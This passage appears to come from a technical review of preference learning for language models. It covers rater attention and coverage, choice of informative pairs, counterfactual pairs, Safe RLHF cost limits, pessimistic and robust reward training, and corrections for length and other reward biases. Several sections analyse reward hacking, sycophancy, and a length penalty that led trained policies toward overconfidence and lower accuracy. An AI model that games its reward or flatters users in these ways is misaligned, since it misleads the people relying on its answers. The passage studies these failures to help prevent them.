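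The safety data may help explain the improvement. Janiak and colleagues took 10,796 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which one response was labelled safe and the other unsafe, so every pair contained some evidence about safety. This gives some support to the idea that developers can fix a poorly measured preference by choosing the right pairs. But PKU-SafeRLHF's raters already expressed a strong preference against fulfilling harmful requests, and the safe responses may also have differed from the unsafe ones in tone. Training a second set of models on pairs chosen without regard to safety would show how much the selection mattered.

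### Isolating weak measurement

To show that weak measurement causes harm, researchers would need to change how often accuracy varies in the training pairs while keeping everything else the same, including the raters, instructions, number of labels, starting model and strength of optimisation. They would also need to repeat the training on several separate batches of labels.

The table uses the earlier style and accuracy example to show what to expect. It compares the original dataset, in which 200 of 10,000 pairs differ in accuracy, with one of the same size in which 2,000 do. The policy and the attentive and inattentive raters (accuracy weights of 1 and 0.3) are the same for both. Shifts in accuracy are in units of $1/\beta$.

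| Raters | Pairs that differ in accuracy | Average shift in accuracy | Standard deviation between batches | Batches where training lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 200 | +0.80 | 0.14 | Almost none |
| Attentive | 2,000 | +0.80 | 0.04 | Almost none |
| Inattentive | 200 | +0.10 | 0.14 | 24% |
| Inattentive | 2,000 | +0.10 | 0.04 | 1% |

More attentive raters raise the policies' average accuracy. Better coverage doesn't change the average, but it makes the policies more alike. An experiment that trains only one policy on each dataset could easily miss the effect of coverage or mistake a lucky batch for an improvement. Poor coverage matters most when raters are also inattentive, because the average gain is then small enough for chance to reverse.

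Real reward models may behave differently. If training stops before a model has learned much from the few pairs that vary accuracy, adding more of those pairs should raise average accuracy too. Researchers could test for over-optimisation in the same experiment by measuring accuracy at several distances from the starting model. A rise followed by a fall would point to over-optimisation, while a steady fall from the start would suggest the reward had the wrong tradeoff even for familiar responses.

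None of these experiments changes only the coverage of the preference data. Wen and colleagues came closest when they replaced their rewards with correctness, but that removed the raters' mistakes and the reward model's errors along with the gaps in the data. In Zhang and colleagues' bold-text experiment, the added pairs all favoured bold text, so they changed the preference in the data as well as the coverage.

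A basic version of the missing experiment would be affordable with small models. Ten policies for each row of the table would be enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about 25% and to detect a threefold difference. Labels would probably be the main expense, since each policy needs its own batch and the attentive raters need time to check the facts.

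## Collecting data that measure the missing tradeoffs

What is wrong with the old labels determines which new ones are worth paying for. If the responses in each pair rarely differ in accuracy, developers need pairs that do. If raters overlook errors, new pairs won't help much until the raters have more time, knowledge or assistance.

| Problem with the data | Data that would help | What would still be missing |
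|---|---|---|
| Responses in a pair rarely differ in accuracy | Pairs that developers select or write to differ in accuracy | Raters who notice the difference |
| Accuracy differs only where confidence does too | Pairs in which the less accurate response is the more confident one | Raters who notice the difference |
| Raters overlook errors | Labels from experts, or from raters with time, tools or a note about the error | Agreement on what matters |
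| Raters' aims conflict with each other's or the developer's | Separate labels for each aim | A decision about how much each aim counts |

Developers can look for the problems in the top two rows before they pay for labels, because both depend on how the responses differ. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that finds these differences without labels, so they suggest using it to compare ways of sampling responses before labeling. Developers can also include some pairs with known errors among those they send to raters, to see how much the raters overlook.

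### Choosing the most informative pairs

Optimal design is a branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to take. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to reward models. They take the activations that feed into the network's last layer as the features, and repeat four steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the labels so far, and use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that a rater would prefer the first response in each unlabelled pair.
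2. Compute what each pair would add to the information matrix, $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,dd^\top$, where $d$ is the difference in features.
3. Select the batch of pairs that gives the matrix the largest determinant.
4. Have raters label the batch, then refit the model.

The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. The larger it is, the smaller the region of weights that fit the data well, and statisticians call a design that maximises it *D-optimal*. If the matrix already includes the earlier labels, adding one pair multiplies its determinant by

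$$\frac{\det(I + v\,dd^\top)}{\det I} = 1 + v\,d^\top I^{-1} d, \qquad v = \hat p(1-\hat p)$$

Here $d^\top I^{-1} d$ is the variance of the current estimate of the pair's reward gap. A pair is therefore worth labelling if the existing data leave its reward gap uncertain and the model doesn't predict that nearly all raters will agree.

In the example with 10,000 pairs, the labels provided 2,500 units of information about style and 50 about accuracy. One more pair that differs by a unit of style raises the determinant by 0.01%, while one that differs by a unit of accuracy raises it by 0.5%, or 50 times as much.

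Suppose the developers add 1,000 pairs that match on style but differ in accuracy. The information about accuracy rises from 50 to 300, so its standard error falls from about 0.14 to 0.06. The 95% interval for how many units of style one unit of accuracy is worth narrows from 1.4–2.6 to 1.7–2.3. If the developers instead added 1,000 ordinary pairs, only 20 would differ in accuracy, and the standard error would barely change. They would need about 50,000 ordinary pairs to get the same improvement.

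Matching responses on style isn't enough if the more accurate response is still usually the more confident one. In a set of 200 pairs where this was true of 190, the error on accuracy was 0.32. Adding 1,000 pairs with the same pattern lowers it to 0.13, while adding 1,000 that are also matched on confidence lowers it to 0.06. Pairs in which the more accurate response is the less confident one work best. The first such pair raises the determinant by 10%, and 180 of them lower the error to 0.10.

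Simpler selection rules can waste labels. Entropy sampling chooses pairs for which the model predicts an even split among raters, but two nearly identical answers meet that condition and reveal almost nothing. Maximum-difference sampling chooses pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, but raters' choices on those pairs are already easy to predict. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods from classical experimental design performed best and gave stable results across settings.

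They also found that each label was more informative when raters could compare responses to different prompts. Such comparisons can measure differences in reward between prompts too, which pairs of responses to the same prompt can't do. But choosing between a good answer about paracetamol and a good sonnet is a strange task, and raters may not do it consistently.

Movva and colleagues provide some evidence for targeted selection with human labels. They used up to 16 conversations per rater in Community Alignment to estimate how much each rater liked paragraphs or lists. With only a few conversations per rater, choosing those with the strongest contrast in format improved predictions more than choosing at random. The gains were only about 1 point of AUC, and format is much easier to see than accuracy.

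*PILAF* (2025) addresses an earlier step, generating the responses that raters compare. In repeated rounds of DPO, its sampling scheme achieved higher rewards while keeping the policy closer to the reference model. But a reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't test how well the scheme works with people who overlook errors.

### Where selection falls short

A high determinant can still leave the tradeoff that matters poorly estimated. A network's last layer may have thousands of features, and the rule may use most of the labels to measure features that hardly affect users. A developer could instead choose pairs to minimise $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma V)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the policy's responses vary and $V$ is the covariance of the errors in the weights. In the earlier model of policy training, the expected loss from uncertain weights was proportional to this quantity.

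If the policy's features are uncorrelated and vary equally, this is *A-optimal* design, which minimises the sum of the variances of the weights. By this criterion, an extra accuracy pair in the 10,000-pair example is worth about 2,500 times as much as an extra style pair. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant partly because it doesn't require inverting the matrix. They also consider minimising the uncertainty in predictions for new responses. Developers would have to specify those responses, which may be worth the effort for safety.

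The features also have to represent accuracy. If the right and wrong doses produce almost the same activations, the computed difference $d$ will be close to zero, and the algorithm will not select the pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, so they may make poor selections while the model is still poor.

Choosing better pairs also doesn't make raters more attentive. Suppose the raters who give accuracy only 0.3 of their full attention label the 1,000 extra pairs. The standard error still falls to 0.06, but the estimate centres on 0.3 instead of the true weight of 1. The extra labels do reduce the chance of an accuracy weight below 0.2, where training made the example policy less accurate, from 24% to 4%. But the interval for the ratio of accuracy to style is now about 0.4 to 0.8, which excludes the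 true ratio of 2.

Selection can even favour pairs whose labels reveal little. If raters split evenly because they can't see an error, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is at its maximum, so the rule ranks the pair highly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* therefore concludes that choosing pairs can't make up for raters' lack of attention.

### Changing one feature at a time

If the available responses don't include suitable pairs, developers can write them. The two responses in a *counterfactual pair* are versions of the same text that ideally differ in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such pairs to test reward models, then used related pairs to correct the models.

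The researchers started with Skywork pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the researchers labelled the preferred response as better than the rewritten one. They then fine-tuned reward models on these new pairs, along with some examples from Chatbot Arena to limit distribution shift.

On the test pairs, the models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The difference between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points on average. Overall scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The results varied widely between features:

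| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction. With 100 test pairs per feature, changes of 3 to 5 points could also be due to chance, but the larger improvements for vagueness and jargon probably are not.

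The labels on the added pairs came from a rule, so this method overrides a preference without measuring it. The two responses in each pair also differ in more than jargon, so the original winner may have been better for many reasons. To learn how much people care about jargon, developers would need raters to compare two versions of the same response that differ only in jargon.

If such a rule is applied to accuracy and the correct answer wins every pair, a larger accuracy weight always fits the labels better. The final weight then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights. Labels like these can train a reward model to prefer correct answers, but they don't determine how heavily it should weigh an error against better style.

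Edits can also change more than developers intend. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o lengthened a sentence about the benefits of exercise, but also added a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. A rater who preferred the longer version may have liked the extra information rather than the length. Comparing two rewrites reduced this problem in the tests, but the training pairs compared an original response with a GPT-4o rewrite. The reward models may therefore have learned partly to penalise signs of rewriting.

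Even a small factual edit can introduce other flaws. Suppose a correct answer says to take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, or eight 500-milligram tablets. Changing only "4" to "8" makes the answer contradict itself, so raters may reject it without knowing the right dose. Developers should change the tablet count too, and check that the two versions otherwise match, including in length and tone.

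### Paying for labels that reflect accuracy

Checking every fact in ordinary responses is expensive. A pair of ten-sentence responses would take 48 minutes to check at the pace of the crowdworkers in the study by Jain and colleagues. Checking 1,000 such pairs would cost about £10,000 at £13 an hour, roughly what Hosking and colleagues paid. If the responses differ in only one sentence, raters only need to check two sentences, which takes about five minutes per pair and reduces the total cost to about £1,000.

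Developers who inserted an error themselves could tell raters where it is. Raters would then only need to decide how much the error matters, which is what the developers want to learn. A note about the error might make it seem more important, so developers should test whether different wordings change the result.

Expert raters can be worth several times the price of ordinary ones. In the attention model, a label from an expert with attention 0.9 provides about nine times as much information as one from a crowdworker with attention 0.3, if their labels split in similar proportions. The expert's labels are also much less biased. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that send each comparison to the rater whose expertise would help most, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation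 and the rater together. Researchers could use pairs with known errors to measure how attentive each rater is.

#### Separate ratings for each quality

A separate question about accuracy would help show whether the rater in the paracetamol example had noticed the wrong dose. If she marks the plain answer as more accurate but still prefers the polished one, she probably noticed the error and thought the presentation made up for it. If she marks the polished answer as more accurate, she was mistaken about the facts. Developers can also use the accuracy ratings to train a model to score accuracy alone.

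The MultiPref dataset, which Kaufmann and colleagues used, records which response raters prefer overall and which they prefer for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Each pair of responses has four annotations, drawn from a pool of 227 crowdworkers with different levels of expertise. The extra questions take time, though, and a confident tone can still mislead raters who are asked directly about accuracy.

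*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper approach. The researchers used GPT-4o to guess which features had determined each existing label, then kept the mix of features stable over several rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose 2.11 points more than with ordinary iterative DPO. But GPT-4o can only infer why a rater made a choice, and the five broad categories it used (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness) don't include accuracy.

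#### Response times and agreement

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses an experiment with tilted bars in which response times reflected how much the bars differed in closeness to the target. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits.

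In MultiPref, however, Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. The raters' extra questions may have obscured the relationship. Using raters' own labels of their preferences as slight or clear improved the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Agreement among the four raters worked better, improving the score by 3.0 points and matching the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, and the experiment doesn't show whether four labels on one pair are better than one label on each of four pairs.

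Neither speed nor agreement reveals an error that raters miss. A rater who doesn't know the safe dose may quickly choose a polished answer that gets it wrong, and other raters may agree with her for the same reason. Treating speed or agreement as a sign of a strong preference would then increase the reward for the wrong answer.

#### Absolute standards

Raters can also judge a response against two fixed standards, or *anchors*, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". Using two standards separates the response's average reward from the spread in the raters' judgements. Suppose the standards sit at 0 and 1 on the reward scale and the judgements follow a normal distribution. If 84% of judgements put a response above the lower standard and 50% put it above the higher one, its average reward is 1 and the standard deviation of the judgements is 1. If the figures are 98% and 50%, the average is still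 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports mixed gains from this method. With MultiPref data and anchors from a DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.4% on RewardBench but fell from 59.3% to 58.2% on another benchmark, PPE-P. With HelpSteer3 data, accuracy rose on both. The anchor labels came from language models and other reward models, which may have contributed knowledge that the human labels lacked, so the results don't show how much human anchor labels would help.

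An anchor could help with safety by giving the reward scale a meaningful zero. If raters with access to the facts mark each response as safe or unsafe to follow, a developer can withhold the unsafe ones without choosing an arbitrary cutoff.

### When raters want the wrong thing

More attentive raters won't help if they understand a response and still prefer something the developer doesn't want, as with Chatbot Arena's votes against refusing toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs where their refusal feature was strongest.

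After Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels, the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its other scores stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. This is a large gain for little work, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. They didn't train a policy on the corrected reward, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown.

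The reversed labels no longer measure what Arena's voters want. Safety accuracy rose as the researchers reversed more labels, so the number they reversed partly determined how much the reward favoured refusal. Going much further down the list might also reverse votes against unnecessary refusals, such as the refusal to write a comic script about indigestion. The same correction shifted the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

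Collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harm avoids the need to reverse a rater's vote. In Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, raters judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also mark each response as safe or unsafe. Developers train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harm labels, and use the safe and unsafe marks to set the zero point of the cost scale. A rater can then record that dangerous instructions are both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, whereas a single label would force her to pick one response overall.

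To train a policy, developers still have to combine the two scores, most simply by subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost score from the helpfulness score. If the instructions score 2 higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 1 higher on cost, the refusal gets the higher combined score only when $\lambda$ is greater than 2. The labels for helpfulness and harm don't show what $\lambda$ should be. Safe RLHF adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the average cost within a limit that someone has to choose.

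Developers could estimate $\lambda$ from raters' overall choices, but the estimate would depend on whose choices they used. Arena's voters would probably give a value near zero or negative, while HH-RLHF's raters would give a positive one. Asking people directly about their priorities may not resolve this either, because the priorities people stated in PRISM predicted little about what they rewarded.

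A developer may also want a different tradeoff from the one that well-informed raters would choose. Suppose the developer decides that polish can never make up for a dangerous dose. If the most polished answers score 4 units higher on style than the plainest, and a dangerous dose lowers accuracy by 1 unit, the accuracy weight has to be more than four times the style weight. The attentive raters in the example would make it only twice the style weight.

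## Training a policy when the reward is uncertain

Better labels narrow the range of rewards that fit the data, but some uncertainty always remains. Developers can train the policy more cautiously where the reward is uncertain, or remove known biases from the reward.

The simplest precaution is a stronger KL penalty, which protects against reward model errors on responses the starting model rarely gives. But as the style and accuracy example showed, it slows useful and harmful changes equally.

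### Lowering scores that the data barely support

A more selective method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each response's score:

$$r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \kappa\,\mathrm{se}(x,y)$$

This is a *lower confidence bound*. The standard error, $\mathrm{se}$, is large for responses unlike those raters compared, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the bound is. With $\kappa = 1.64$, the true value should fall below the bound only about 5% of the time. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, developers have to measure both terms relative to a baseline response to the same prompt.

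*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies such a bound to best-of-$n$ selection and proves that the chosen response's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The bound helps in the earlier example, where one response in 20 was of an unfamiliar kind with a quality of −1. When the reward model overrated that kind by 2, it scored 1, while ordinary responses scored 0. If developers know that the standard error for unfamiliar responses is 2, they can subtract one standard error, which lowers the score of those responses to −1. Selection then avoids them, and the loss in quality disappears.

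The bound can also protect against a badly estimated tradeoff. Suppose the baseline is a plain, correct answer, and the alternative is a wrong answer that is equally confident, one unit more polished and one unit less accurate. With the true weights, the wrong answer scores 0.5 lower. In the dataset where accuracy and confidence nearly always varied together, the accuracy weight had a standard error of 0.32, so an unlucky batch of labels might put it at 0.4 instead of 1. The wrong answer would then score 0.1 higher than the baseline, but its lower bound would be 0.43 below the baseline, so the correct answer would still be preferred.

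Labels from inattentive raters give an accuracy weight of about 0.3, which puts the wrong answer 0.2 ahead. With the original 10,000 pairs, the lower bound on that lead is −0.03, just low enough to reject the wrong answer. With a million pairs from the same raters, the bound rises to 0.18 and the wrong answer wins. The extra labels remove the protection because the only rewards that still fit them have accuracy weights close to the same incorrect value.

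Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a version in which the KL coefficient also sets the degree of caution. They replace the reward with

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards for one response. If these follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Two familiar ways of combining an ensemble are extreme cases of the formula: the average score when $\beta$ is very large, and the lowest score when it is close to zero. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The average is 1.4, and the formula gives −0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. If all ten score it 2, the result is 2 for any $\beta$, even if the answer is dangerous.

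The paper is purely theoretical, and its advice depends on a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, that estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian argument leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, which raises the reward of uncertain responses. Pessimism is therefore a choice to guard against bad outcomes, and uncertainty alone doesn't require it.

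This choice can have an awkward effect when accuracy is the poorly measured feature. Suppose developers subtract $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ and measure uncertainty from the starting model's average response. In the linear example, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the policy's features and $V$ is the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights $\hat w$. Completing the square, as before, gives an average shift of

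$$\big(\Sigma^{-1} + V/\beta^2\big)^{-1}\hat w/\beta$$

The table shows the shifts in units of $1/\beta$, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the same policy as before.

| Raters | Standard error of accuracy weight | Ordinary reward: style, accuracy | Pessimistic reward: style, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.14 | +0.10, +0.80 | +0.12, +0.74 |
| Attentive | 0.32 | +0.10, +0.80 | +0.19, +0.56 |
| Inattentive | 0.14 | +0.38, +0.10 | +0.38, +0.09 |

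Pessimism makes the policy gain less accuracy and, with attentive raters, more style. The penalty discourages any change in accuracy, including an improvement, because the data provide little evidence of what the change is worth. If developers measure uncertainty relative to an expert-checked answer that is two units more accurate than average, the accuracy shift in the second row rises from 0.56 to 0.86, but only because the expert supplies information that the data lack.

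### Training against the worst plausible reward

Robust methods apply the same caution to a whole policy. They choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in some set $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The protection depends on which rewards are in the set. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes one such set for linear rewards, a confidence region around the fitted weights. With a million labels from inattentive raters, that region contains only accuracy weights close to 0.3, so the least favourable reward is about as wrong as the fitted one.

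A wider set may include the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward among those that correlate with the learned one, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods across several environments. In the style and accuracy example, the true reward and the inattentive raters' reward correlate at 0.67 on the starting model's responses. A set that allows correlations that low would include the true reward, but it would also include rewards that differ just as much in other directions, and the labels don't show which is right. If the set contains every linear reward with the same variance and at least that correlation, the best policy still moves in the direction of the fitted reward, but not as far.

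Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER, which brings a robust objective to direct preference optimisation. It trains against unfavourable rewards and adds a weighted form of entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. It can therefore learn from well-covered responses even if they are far from what the initial model would produce. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy the dataset covers well. This addresses Type I reward hacking, in which a poor response wins a few comparisons by luck.

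In Type II reward hacking, a good response appears in few comparisons and loses them, so training makes the initial model worse. To counter this, dynamic labels change during training so that untrustworthy pairs have less and less influence. In the earlier medical example, they are meant to stop a few unlucky labels from making the model recommend a pharmacist much less often.

The combined method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, and maintained or improved performance on tests of truthfulness and mathematical reasoning. However, the theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the *true* reward. If raters overlook wrong doses in thousands of pairs, the data will include many polished wrong answers that raters preferred, and POWER will have no statistical basis for discounting them.

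### Limits on harm

Developers can also keep safety out of the reward and set a limit on harm:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a response, and $C$ is the highest acceptable average cost. Safe RLHF solves this kind of problem by raising $\lambda$, the weight on cost, while the policy's average cost exceeds $C$.

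Suppose the starting model gives a dangerous dose in 5% of its answers, and these answers score 1 point higher than safe ones because they are more polished. With $\beta = 0.5$, unconstrained training raises their share to 28%. If each dangerous dose counts as 1 toward the constraint and the limit is 1%, $\lambda$ has to be about 1.8. If the dangerous answers scored 3 points higher, $\lambda$ would rise to about 3.8 and their share would still be 1%. The constraint thus protects against a badly estimated tradeoff between polish and danger, because developers choose the limit directly.

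Limiting the danger that a cost model predicts doesn't protect against danger the model fails to detect. If the model misses three in five dangerous doses, training holds the detected ones to 1% of answers but lets the missed ones become more common, and about 20% of answers end up dangerous. More labels won't help if the raters overlook the same doses, but a program that checks each dose against a medical reference could, because it adds information the raters lacked.

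A limit on the average rate of dangerous answers can also miss a problem concentrated in one topic. If questions about one drug made up 5% of all prompts, a policy could give dangerous answers to 20% of them and still meet a 1% limit, as long as all its other answers were safe.

### Removing a bias that developers know about

None of these methods can correct an error shared by every reward they use. Developers who find such an error another way, for instance with counterfactual pairs, can try to remove it from the reward directly.

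Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this inside the reward model, without retraining it. They collect the final-layer activations for answers with and without an unwanted feature, such as extra length. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then remove this direction from every activation $h$ before the model computes its score:

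$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

They tested five reward models on school maths problems, using short and long versions of the same correct answer. An older model picked the correct answer over a wrong one more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did so more often when it was short. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2.

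The results on uncertainty matter more for safety. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored hedged ones higher where they had ranked the plain answers wrongly. So the activations seem to contain some of the information needed to reward caution sensibly, though the original scores reflected little of it.

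This method did not work well against sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these biases depend on context and are too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture them.

Even for length, the right strength of correction is hard to judge in advance. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies on maths problems with a reward that favoured short answers, using four strengths of correction. Response length changed by −35.2% with no correction, −4.2% and +12.8% at the two intermediate strengths, and +33.6% with the full correction. The full correction therefore created an incentive to write more that was almost as strong as the original incentive to write less.

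### When a correction moves the problem

Lamparth and colleagues describe a subtler failure, which they call *reward bias substitution*. If longer responses no longer earn a higher reward, training will favour other ways of scoring well, which may include another unwanted feature, such as confidence.

Their analysis starts with a simple correction. Developers choose a fixed set of test responses, the *audit distribution*, and measure some features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ of each response. They find the weights $g$ with which a linear combination of these features best predicts the learned reward, then subtract the part due to the unwanted feature $i$:

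$$M_i(\hat r) = \hat r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

On the test responses, the corrected reward has a weight of exactly zero on feature $i$ and unchanged weights on the others, so an audit for the targeted bias will always pass. To find out whether the correction worked, developers have to compare policies trained on the original and corrected rewards.

| Change in true reward | No other unwanted feature shifts | Another unwanted feature shifts |
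|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which test responses developers used to estimate $g$, and the paper treats this as a further category.

Its main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Three features are enough for the proof, such as length, confidence and accuracy. The learned reward is the sum of the three, and the true reward is accuracy alone. The features are uncorrelated in the test responses, and the correction removes length. Four starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. The table gives the effects of the correction in units of $1/\beta$ (the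 0.25 in the third row could be any positive number below 0.5).

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

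The reward, the correction and the test responses are the same in every row, so every score computed from them is also the same, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of each test response.

Confidence falls in the second and third rows, which does not seem harmful. The categories include any shift in an unwanted feature, up or down, so they can label an improvement as contamination. But if length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5, confidence would rise by the same amount and the theorem would still hold.

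The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead but doesn't establish how often. It also assumes that the test responses differ from the starting model's. If developers test on the starting model's responses and know $\beta$, they can reweight those responses to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate is poor when training favours responses the starting model rarely gives.

A second theorem states that measuring the features and the true reward on both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcome categories, but developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure.

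### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty.

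| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge with open answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

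The runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and TriviaQA accuracy, so preference training alone didn't cause the damage here. This is a reason not to blame the preference data for every loss of accuracy in a trained model. But the reward model didn't prevent the damage when a penalty was added. At the largest penalty, saving 34 tokens added 2.7 points of reward, presumably more than the reward model deducted for the errors that came with shorter answers.

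It is less clear how much of this is substitution. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work out the answer, which would be closer to overcorrection. The authors suggest that the two effects are linked, since a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confidence.

The experiment also tested whether penalizing length made the trained models more sycophantic, and found no significant change. An increase had seemed likely because, in 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users who were at fault in a dispute, the responses that took the user's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter. A correlation between two features is a reason to measure both, but it doesn't guarantee that a model penalized for one will shift to the other.

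### What developers of corrections report

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools responses to different prompts, but a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. On school maths problems, best-of-$n$ accuracy with one reward model fell by 3.6 points.

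The paper also surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the paper's own retests. One of those two is a method by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey. It still improved results for four of five reward models. Twelve other works report better trained policies but don't report what happened to a stated list of features the correction didn't target. The remaining 13 don't measure the change in true reward on a trained policy. None of the 30 has enough evidence to establish a clean success, and none measures confidence in the trained policy's responses.

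Twelve of the corrections still improved the policy by some measure, and a developer may reasonably accept a small shift in confidence in exchange.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a correction use the corrected reward for best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, then measure at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting responses. They also recommend testing on two starting models from different families, because the theorem shows that the same correction can help one model and harm another. Developers should also report the overall scale of the reward before and after the correction. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a correction that shrinks the reward can seem to remove a bias when it has only weakened training.

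The paper's main experiment used only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and one reward model. Its categories depend on averages, so they would miss a policy that became overconfident on medical questions and equally underconfident elsewhere. Passing the recommended test shows only that the measured features didn't shift. For example, a policy could respond to a length penalty by leaving out warnings, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy might not reveal it.

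No independent reply or replication seems to have appeared yet, nor does any correction that meets the full test. *Unlocking the Critic* partly meets that test by reporting both accuracy and length for the trained policies, but length is the feature its method was meant to correct. Adding confidence and sycophancy would mean scoring responses that the trained policies can already generate, which should take far fewer resources than training them did.
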